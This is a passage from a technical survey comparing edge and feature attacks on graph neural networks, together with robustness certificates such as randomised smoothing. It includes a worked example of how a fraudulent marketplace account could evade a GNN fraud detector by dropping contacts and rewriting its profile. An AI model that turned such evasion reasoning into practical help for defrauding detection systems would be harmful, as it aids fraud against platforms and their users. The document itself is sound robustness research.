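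An edge attacker can imitate this procedure by treating edges as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the attacker follows the gradient to a fractional solution and then uses each value as the probability of changing that edge. The random draw matches the fractional solution on average, but a particular draw may do much less harm. If the solution gives 50 edges a value of 0.1 each, a draw changes about five of them, and those five may be an ineffective combination. White-box access therefore helps an attacker of real-valued features more than an attacker of edges. None of these experiments compared the two attacks directly, so they do not show whether this difference cancels the advantage of attacking edges.

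### Transfer from a surrogate model

A grey-box attack succeeds only if changes chosen to harm the surrogate also harm the victim. Researchers measure this with a transfer ratio, the accuracy the victim loses divided by the accuracy the surrogate loses. If the surrogate loses 20 percentage points and the victim loses 15, the ratio is 75%.

Mafi and colleagues designed feature changes against a GCN and applied them to four other architectures: GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. With real-valued features, the changes were 97% to 104% as effective on these architectures as on the GCN. On Cora-ML, for example, the GCN lost 57.4 points and the others lost 56.0 to 58.3. Two ordinary gradient attacks transferred about as well, so the result does not depend on the new attack's design.

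The study's explanation is that all five architectures learn much the same harmful direction in feature space. The strength of the attack may also have contributed to the similar accuracy losses. The attack moves every paper's features in the same direction, which could push most predictions into a single class. Models that put most papers in one class would all lose about the same accuracy, even if they responded differently to a weaker attack.

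On Cora and Citeseer, where the original features are binary, the new attack kept only 20% to 73% of its effect according to the detailed results (the main text gives 21% to 69%), and the gradient attacks transferred better. The new attack was also much weaker on the GCN itself, lowering accuracy by 17.2 points on Cora and 12.5 on Citeseer.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Di and colleagues (2022) give figures for edge changes that allow a rough comparison. They used Metattack with a budget of 10% of the edges and trained a GCN and a GAT on the attacked graphs. On Cora, the GCN lost 10.5 points and the GAT lost 8.5. The table shows how much of each attack's effect on a GCN carried over to a GAT.

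| Attack | Changes | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Edges | 80% | 65% |
| Gradient, 40 steps | Features | 79% | 66% |
| Gradient, one step | Features | 77% | 63% |
| Mafi and colleagues | Features | 50% | 22% |

Edge changes seem to carry over no better than feature changes chosen by gradient. The close match between them is unreliable, because Metattack lowered accuracy on Citeseer by only a few points, so small random differences change the ratio a lot. The attacks also differed in timing, since the edge attack came before training and the feature attacks came after it. On Polblogs, a network of blogs whose features only identify each blog, the edge attack kept only 44% of its effect.

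Mafi and colleagues also tested which part of the attacker's knowledge matters. On Cora-ML, an attack with the best allocation of changes across papers but a random feature direction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The best direction with a random allocation lowered it by 11.2 points, and combining the best direction and allocation lowered it by 57.4. The gap between 11.2 and 57.4 overstates the importance of allocation, because the random allocation moves some papers in opposite directions and their changes partly cancel. When every paper moved by the same amount in the best direction, the attack did only 3 to 10 points less damage than with the best allocation. Knowing which features affect the model's predictions therefore helps a feature attacker much more than knowing how many neighbours each paper has.

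With a large budget, the attacker may not need even that knowledge. On Pubmed, at the largest budget, shifting every feature of every paper by the same amount did slightly more harm than the calculated attack.

### Changing features at a few nodes

In black-box studies, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, but the studies differ in what else they allow. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020), the attacker cannot see the model's predictions either. The attacker can change the features of at most $r$ nodes, each with a degree below a limit $m$, which rules out the best-connected nodes.

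To choose the nodes, the attacker imagines someone walking through the graph at random, following one edge at each step. If $M$ contains the probabilities of each step and the model has $L$ layers, node $i$ receives the score

$$I_i=\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

Each term is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from node $j$ ends at $i$. A high total means the features of $i$ reach many other nodes with substantial weight. The attacker can calculate the score from the edges alone, and picks the permitted nodes with the highest scores. Ma, Ding and Mei also show that, once the changes are strong enough, each additional node adds fewer errors.

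An attacker who knows which nodes to change must still work out which features to change. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), a follow-up with a very similar set-up, uses 20 sets of gradients to find the important features. It keeps the features for which at least 80% of the gradients agree on the direction, and from these selects the ones with the largest average effect, which make up 2% of all features. The attacker then changes those features by 10 at 1% of the nodes.

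On a network the size of Cora, this means changing 28 features at each of 27 papers. If the features were word entries of 0 or 1, each change would be ten times as large as adding a word. The total Euclidean distance would be about 275, compared with the limit of 10 in Mafi and colleagues' experiments. An attacker confined to a few nodes can evidently compensate with very large changes if nobody checks whether the values are plausible.

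Researchers disagree about how little these attackers know. The follow-up paper describes its set-up as completely black-box, but Li, Di and colleagues left both attacks out of their comparison because, they write, the published code uses the model's parameters and the node labels to estimate which features matter. Both attacks change only features, so their results don't show how the harm from changing features compares with the harm from changing edges.

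### Searching for edges with 50 queries

Wang and colleagues give their black-box attacker more information. The attacker can submit altered graphs to the model and see the confidence it assigns to each class. By default, the attacker may change five of the target's own edges and submit 50 queries. The method comes from research on bandits, problems in which a player learns an option's reward only by trying it.

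A limit on queries seriously hinders edge attacks because there are so many possible edges. One standard way to estimate a gradient tests every possible edge of the target separately, which takes about 5,400 queries per step on Cora. The bandit attack makes one query per step. A competing attack based on reinforcement learning needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to do as well, and with the same number of queries its success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points lower.

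It is less clear how much the bandit attack learns from its queries. At each step, it moves the current solution in a random direction by a distance that depends on the loss. With the reported settings and a margin of 0.5, a typical entry of the solution on Cora would move by about 2,600, although entries must stay between 0 and 1. The latest random direction would then outweigh the information from earlier queries, and the search would resemble trying one random set of edges after another. However, a baseline that changed random edges did worse than the attack, which counts against this interpretation.

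The attack's theoretical guarantee assumes a convex loss, meaning one without separate low points where a search can get stuck. According to the paper itself, the loss is often not convex, so the guarantee often does not apply.

The success rate, above 80% on GCNs, shows that an attacker can find harmful edges without the model's parameters or a surrogate model. This is plausible on a citation network, where most papers belong to a different topic from the target and could therefore be harmful neighbours. Wang and colleagues compared their attack only with other edge attacks, so it is unknown how well an attacker could find harmful word changes with 50 queries.

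### One budget for edges and features

Of the black-box attacks in this section, only PEEGA, developed by Li, Di and colleagues, directly compares edge changes with feature changes. The attacker sees the graph and the features, but no labels, parameters or predictions. At each step, PEEGA estimates the effect of every possible edge change and feature change, and makes the change with the highest score.

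Without the model's weights, PEEGA cannot estimate harm. It measures how far the changes shift each node's averaged features, and also how far they move a node away from its original neighbours. The main part of the quantity it tries to increase is

$$\sum_{v}\left\|\left(\hat{A}'^2X'\right)_v-\left(\hat{A}^2X\right)_v\right\|_p$$

where $p$ determines how the shifts in separate words combine into one distance. Li, Di and colleagues tried values of 1, 2 and 3.

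The choice of $p$ can determine whether changing an edge or a word produces the larger shift. In the earlier example, papers have 18 words and four neighbours, and the five papers in a neighbourhood share six of their words. After one plain averaging step, changing a word shifts five averages by 0.2 each, a total of 1 for any $p$. Linking two such papers from neighbourhoods with no words in common produces a total shift of 12 for $p=1$, 1.7 for $p=2$ and 0.97 for $p=3$, so the edge has the larger effect at $p=1$ and $p=2$ but a slightly smaller one at $p=3$. PEEGA's choices between edges and words are therefore poor evidence of which change does more harm to a trained model.

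The resulting damage is easier to interpret. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the attacked graph, where the attacker's budget is 10% of the number of edges. MinMax is a white-box attack that alternates between changing edges and updating the model.

| Attack | Knowledge | Changes | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.4% | 72.0% | 95.8% |
| PGD | White-box | Edges | 81.0% | 70.9% | 85.8% |
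| MinMax | White-box | Edges | 78.9% | 70.5% | 77.4% |
| Metattack | Grey-box | Edges | 72.8% | 67.3% | 80.3% |
| GF-Attack | Black-box | Edges | 83.7% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| PEEGA | Black-box | Edges and features | 75.3% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

Attackers with more knowledge did not reliably do more damage. PEEGA, which uses only the graph and the features, did more damage than both white-box attacks on all three networks. GF-Attack uses the same information but did almost no damage on the citation networks. One reason is that the victim retrains the model after the attack, which replaces the parameters the white-box attackers knew.

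The attacker in PEEGA may also know more than the method's description suggests. Li, Di and colleagues calculate its objective on the training nodes, so the attacker has to know which nodes these are, though not their labels. This helps in a training-time attack, because changes near the training nodes do much of the harm.

The table does not separate the damage caused by changing edges from the damage caused by changing words. Li, Di and colleagues write that attackers with limited budgets tend to choose edges, and they built a defence that assumes features remain trustworthy. The defence adds links between nodes with similar features, strengthens each node's own features and connects nodes a few steps apart. After PEEGA's attack on Cora, it reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the GCN. Most of the words must have remained useful for the defence to work so well, which fits an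 attack that mainly changed edges.

### New nodes with weighted edges

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) presents an attack that needs no gradients, surrogate model or training. The attacker queries the model once to get its outputs for all nodes, then uses them to calculate how strongly to connect each existing node to new nodes added at test time. By default the new nodes have no features, so the harm comes from changing how existing features spread.

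An attack that added 27 nodes to Cora, 1% of the network, lowered the accuracy of a GCN without a ReLU by only 0.7 points, but adding 135 nodes lowered it by 41.6. Connecting 135 new nodes at random lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, more than the 28.3 points from the strongest of four earlier injection attacks. Most of the damage from adding 135 nodes therefore required no knowledge of the model.

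The attacker has unusual power because it can give the new edges fractional weights. The budget limits the sum of the squared weights. With 135 new nodes, the limit is roughly 663, the same as for 663 ordinary edges. If the attacker spread it evenly over all possible connections to the new nodes, each edge would have a weight of only 0.04, but every existing paper would gain a total weight of about 5.7, compared with the average paper's 3.9 real edges. The new weights would add up to more than 20 times the total weight of 663 ordinary edges. Weighted edges thus let an attacker spread many tiny changes over the whole graph, as real-valued features do.

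The next table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on Cora with 135 new nodes. It includes GraphSAGE, which averages neighbours' features and processes a node's own features separately.

| Model | Features of the new nodes | Calculated connections | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 39.0 | 30.8 |
| GraphSAGE | None | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| GraphSAGE | Random words | 7.4 | 8.7 |
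| GraphSAGE | Copied from real papers | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| GraphSAGE | Random real values | 54.5 | 52.5 |

For GraphSAGE, the features of the new nodes mattered far more than the choice of connections. The harmful features gave every word a positive value, which never happens in real papers. Checking for permitted feature values would block that version of the attack, and checking edge weights would block the main attack wherever the weights should be 0 or 1.

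Kohli and Sikdar also found that summing neighbours' features instead of averaging them raised GraphSAGE's loss from 3.1 to 49.3 points with featureless nodes. Averaging divides by the total edge weight, which limits the effect of many small edges. The attack does not change existing nodes' features, so it offers no comparison with an ordinary feature attack.

### Who can change what

Because even random connections do damage, what an attacker can change has to be considered separately from what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the model perfectly may still be unable to make the changes that would harm it most.

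An online marketplace might use a GNN to identify fraudulent accounts from their profiles and the accounts they deal with. Several people might want to mislead the GNN, and each can change something different.

| Attacker | Edges | Features | Similar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of one fraudulent account | Its own | Its own profile | Wang and colleagues, for edges |
| Hijacker of several accounts that cannot form new links | None | Those accounts' profiles | Ma, Ding and Mei |
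| Someone who registers new accounts | Those of the new accounts | Those of the new accounts | Kohli and Sikdar |
| Insider who can edit the database | Any | Any | PEEGA |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model takes one plain average of the scores of an account and its contacts, and a positive average means fraud. The fraudulent account has four contacts, and all five accounts score +1. Ordinary accounts score −1, and completely rewriting a profile can change its score from +1 to −1.

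If the owner can link to ordinary accounts freely, five new links bring the average to zero and a sixth makes it negative. Changing the profile alone cannot make the average negative, because even a complete rewrite leaves four scores of +1 and one of −1, for an average of 0.6. It does reduce the number of new links needed from six to four.

Links are harder to add if they require consent. If one in five ordinary accounts accepts a request, getting six links takes about 30 requests, and that many might look suspicious. But the owner may not need anyone's consent to drop contacts. Removing all four leaves the account with its own score of +1, so this alone achieves nothing. If the owner also rewrites the profile, the score becomes −1 and the account passes as ordinary. This attack works only because the owner can change both edges and features.

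The hijacker, who can change only profiles, needs control of three of the five accounts. Rewriting those three profiles brings the average to −0.2. The target's own account need not be one of them. Mafi and colleagues compared changes to a target paper's words with changes to its neighbours' words only. On Cora, five changes to the target altered 23.0% of predictions, and five among its neighbours altered 19.0%. On Citeseer, the figures were 19.5% and 15.5%.

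A new account is the easiest case for an attacker. It has no contacts yet, so its profile alone determines the prediction and the attacker doesn't need to create links. The advantage of changing edges in this marketplace therefore depends on whether an account already has contacts that count against it and whether its owner can add ordinary accounts as contacts without their agreement.

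## What robustness proofs say about edge and feature changes

A successful attack proves that someone can change a prediction, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no one can, because the attacker may have searched badly or known too little about the model. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction, however much the attacker knows.

Most certificates use a bound that is easier to compute than the true worst case, so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe. Suppose a proof covers 50 of 100 papers at a budget of ten changes, and an attack within that budget changes the predictions for another 30. We don't know whether the remaining 20 are safe. A low share of certified predictions can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the bound is loose.

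### Word changes on a GCN

In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) certified a GCN against changes to its word features. They kept the weights and edges fixed and looked for the feature changes that lower the classification margin most. An exact search is too slow because each word feature can only be 0 or 1 and the ReLU makes the problem non-convex.

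They therefore loosened both conditions. A word entry may take any value from 0 to 1, and a ReLU's output may lie anywhere in a triangle that contains its true values. For example, if the attacker can move a ReLU's input between −1 and 1, the true output at input 0 is 0, but the loosened version allows any output from 0 to 0.5. This turns the search into a linear programme, which is much easier to solve. The loosened problem allows everything a real attacker could do and more, so its lowest margin is never above the true lowest margin. If that margin is positive against every rival class, the prediction is safe.

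The budget limited the total number of word changes in the target paper and all papers within two edges of it. No paper could have more than 1% of the vocabulary changed, or about 29 words on Cora-ML. The table gives the share of papers certified against 12 changes and the largest number of changes each paper was certified against, averaged over all papers.

| Network | Certified at 12, ordinary training | Certified at 12, robust training | Average largest number, ordinary | Average largest number, robust |
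|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 16.4 | 35.6 |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 6.8 | 18.5 |
| Pubmed | 15% | 63% | 5.8 | 47.6 |

Zügner and Günnemann also found that, with ordinary training, attacks that changed 12 words succeeded on about a quarter of the papers in Cora-ML and two thirds of those in Citeseer. The low figure for Citeseer is mostly due to a weak model, since the proof left only about 16% of papers undecided. These attacks also show that changing words can be quite harmful once an attacker can change a dozen of them.

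Robust training penalises the model whenever its worst-case margin is too small. It more than quadrupled the certified share on Citeseer and changed accuracy on unlabelled papers by at most one percentage point on any of the three networks. A GCN's resistance to word changes therefore depends heavily on the weights it learns.

### An exact proof for edge changes

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certified a different model, π-PPNP, against edge changes. A neural network first gives each paper a score for every topic from its own words. The model then averages the scores of all papers, with weights from a random walk. The walker starts at the target $v$, follows a random link with probability 0.85 at each step, and otherwise jumps back to $v$. If $\pi_{vu}$ is the share of time the walker spends at paper $u$, the margin between the predicted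 topic $c_0$ and a rival $c$ is

$$m_v=\sum_u \pi_{vu}\left(H_{u,c_0}-H_{u,c}\right)$$

where $H$ contains the scores. By changing edges, the attacker can only steer the walker towards papers that favour the rival.

If the budget limits only the number of changes at each paper, an algorithm can find the worst graph exactly. It starts with any permitted set of changes and calculates how much a visit to each paper is worth to the attacker. It then switches the permitted links at each paper that help the attacker most, and repeats both steps until the set stops changing. Because the search is exact, it finds a successful attack on every prediction it can't certify.

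Many more predictions were certifiable when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. Because the proof is exact, the size of this gap reflects the model. Chen and colleagues' search for the most harmful single edge led to the same conclusion for a GCN. The certificates assume unusual conditions: links are one-way, the attacker cannot change a set of links that keeps the graph connected, and the attacker may change links at every paper at once.

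A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann use a looser bound for that case.

Robust training raised the share of certified papers by around 13% when the attacker could only remove edges, a much smaller gain than it brought against word changes. The models and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the earlier indication that harm from edges depends less on the learned weights. Lowering the chance of following links, which gives more weight to the target's own words, also increased the number of certified papers and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

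### Randomised smoothing

A comparison of edges and words needs one method that can certify both. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use randomised smoothing, which works with any GNN and has four steps:

1. Flip edges or word entries at random, with fixed probabilities, to make a noisy copy of the graph.
2. Let the GNN classify the target in many noisy copies, and predict the class with the most votes.
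3. Estimate a lower limit for that class's true share of the votes. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and 99% confidence.
4. Calculate the smallest share the class could have after an attack. If it is still above one half, the prediction is safe.

The last step works because noise can hide the attacker's changes. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none, and the correct class receives 99% of the votes on the clean graph. If the attacker adds one edge, the noise deletes it in 80% of copies. Those copies have the same distribution as noisy copies of the clean graph, so the correct class keeps at least 0.8 × 99% = 79.2% of the votes, even if the GNN is wrong in every other copy. After $r$ additions, its share is at least $0.8^r \times 0.99$.

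Now suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges instead. The noise had already deleted those edges in a share $0.8^r$ of the clean graph's noisy copies. At worst, all the wrong votes, which were 1% of the total, came from these copies, so the share of wrong votes after the attack is at most $0.01/0.8^r$.

| Edges changed | Smallest share of correct votes, edges added | Smallest share of correct votes, edges deleted |
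|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 50.7% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 97.6% |
| 17 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 44.5% |

The same votes therefore certify three additions but 17 deletions. Even a unanimous vote could not certify a fourth addition, because $0.8^4$ is below one half.

If the noise also adds edges, the calculation groups the noisy copies by how many of the attacker's changed entries the noise has flipped. For $r$ changes there are only $r+1$ groups, however large the graph. The proof then assumes the worst possible classifier, which makes its errors in the groups that become most common after the attack.

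### Additions and deletions

Real graphs and texts consist mostly of zeros, so noise must add entries much more rarely than it deletes them. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping each entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random edges, compared with about six real ones. The next table gives the average number of word changes they could certify for a GCN at different noise levels.

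| Chance of adding an absent word | Chance of deleting a present word | Certified additions | Certified deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 3.38 | 9.99 |
| 1% | 80% | 4.94 | 12.65 |
| 0% | 80% | 2.14 | 18.66 |

Both numbers in a row come from the same model and the same votes. They differ only because of the noise, and the difference disappears when the two probabilities are equal. In the last row, no paper can have more than three certified additions, so an average of 2.14 is close to the maximum.

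Bojchevski and colleagues found that edge additions were the hardest changes to certify. They suggest this is because most papers have few edges, so a few false ones can easily mislead the model. That may well be true, but their certificates are poor evidence for it, because noise that mainly deletes edges gives small guarantees for additions regardless of the model. The exact proof for π-PPNP is better evidence that additions do more harm.

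They also point out that a guarantee against deletions can protect against an attacker who has already added edges. If the observed graph contains five false edges, the clean graph is five deletions away, and a certificate for five deletions proves that the model would make the same prediction on the clean graph. But the votes must come from the attacked graph, and the attack may have reduced the majority, so the number of papers certified on clean data does not show how many would still have this protection after an attack.

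### Edges and words under the same method

Bojchevski and colleagues used smoothing to certify the robustness of three GNNs on Cora-ML to word changes and, separately, to edge changes. Robustness to word changes was generally easier to certify. The GAT was the most robust of the three to word changes, while APPNP, which spreads scores in much the same way as π-PPNP, was the most robust to edge changes. They plot the certified shares but don't give the numbers in the text.

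This is the closest match available, since the data, the architectures and the method of proof are the same. The noise is not. In an experiment that certified both kinds of change together, noise deleted edges with probability 0.4 and words with probability 0.6. It added either with probability 0.00002. These settings make a large difference to what a given vote can prove about one kind of change by itself:

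| Attacker's change | Largest share of wrong votes that still allows a certificate |
|---|---|
| One word added | 16.7% |
| One edge added | 0.0017% |
| One word deleted | 30% |
| One edge deleted | 20% |

An added edge remains in 60% of the noisy copies, so the attacker could win the vote if the GNN misclassified all of those copies. Ruling this out requires observing almost no errors on the clean graph's noisy copies, a few of which contain the same edge by chance. An added word remains in only 40% of copies, so errors on those copies alone could not give the attacker a majority. The thresholds assume that the correct class needs more than half the votes. The experiments used a slightly more lenient rule that compares the top two classes.

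With 99% of votes correct, these settings certify seven deleted words but only four deleted edges, so part of the gap between words and edges comes from the choice of noise. Noise in the words improved the GCN's accuracy, much as randomly dropping inputs during training can, but accuracy fell as noise in the edges increased. Using as much noise for edges as for words would therefore make the GCN less accurate. Because the GCN needs most of its edges intact, there is a limit to what smoothing can prove about them.

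The gap between edges and features seems to be smaller when models classify whole graphs. On MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds, Bojchevski and colleagues certified a large share of graphs against both added and deleted edges, and reported similar results for node features. Small, dense graphs like these can evidently tolerate the noise used, which added edges with probability 0.2, ten thousand times the rate in the joint experiment on Cora-ML.

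### Guarantees from ignoring edges

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) certified more edge changes on Cora by using much more noise. Of the 100 papers they tested with a smoothed GCN, 55 were both classified correctly and certified at five edge changes, 50 at ten and 49 at 15. The guarantee covers only changes to the edges of the paper being classified.

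By default, the noise adds or removes each possible edge with probability 0.3. A paper in Cora has 2,707 possible edges, so it gains about 812 random neighbours and keeps fewer than three of its roughly four real ones. At a probability of 0.5, the noisy edges contain no information about the real edges or the attacker's changes, so the guarantee covers any number of edge changes. A features-only network is also unaffected by edge changes, and it reached 56% accuracy in the early comparison with a GCN. A large certified number of edges is therefore useful only if the smoothed model is clearly more accurate than a features-only network.

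Wang, Jia and colleagues also prove that their bound is the best possible if nothing is known about the GNN except its votes. For any larger budget, some classifier with the same votes would fail. But that classifier may behave very differently from a GCN. It could change its prediction whenever one particular edge is present, regardless of the words in the paper at the other end. A proof that used the GCN's weights might certify more changes.

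### Retrained models and average guarantees

The certificates above do not cover training-time attacks, which also change the weights. Smoothing could in principle cover them, because it assumes nothing about the classifier and so could treat the whole training process as part of it. But this would require training a separate model for each noisy copy, which is 10,000 models with Wang, Jia and colleagues' default settings and a million with those of Bojchevski and colleagues.

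*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) studies expected robustness and includes a bound for attacks that change both edges and features. The thesis links a GNN's expected robustness to whether its weight matrices are orthonormal. Such matrices cannot lengthen a vector, so they cannot enlarge a feature change. GCORN, a variant of GCN, applies this constraint during training to resist feature attacks. A bound on expected robustness describes an average, so it does not rule out a successful attack on a particular paper and cannot raise or lower the certified numbers of edges and words given above.

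### Weak models or loose proofs?

The guarantees can depend considerably on the method of proof. Bojchevski and colleagues compared smoothing with the two earlier certificates. On a GCN, smoothing did slightly better against deleted words and worse against added ones. For removed edges, it certified many more papers than Bojchevski and Günnemann's bound for a total budget. That improvement may come partly from the smoothed models being more robust than the originals, and not only from a tighter proof. Still, a small guarantee from the earlier bound is weak evidence that an attacker could succeed.

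The evidence that edge changes expose a real weakness is strongest where proofs and attacks agree. For π-PPNP with limits at each paper, every prediction can be classified as safe or unsafe, and allowing added edges greatly reduces the number of safe ones. For a GCN, Chen and colleagues found a single harmful edge for about 80% of papers in Cora, so no valid certificate for that model could cover even one arbitrary edge change at those papers. On Cora-ML, the proof for word changes certifies 54% of papers against 12 changes. The two GCNs differ in training and in the version of the data, but loose bounds can't explain the contrast, since a tighter proof could only raise the 54% and a better attack could only raise the 80%. When each edge and each word counts as one change, the smaller guarantees for edges reflect a real weakness of the GCN, although smoothing gives a poor measure of its size.
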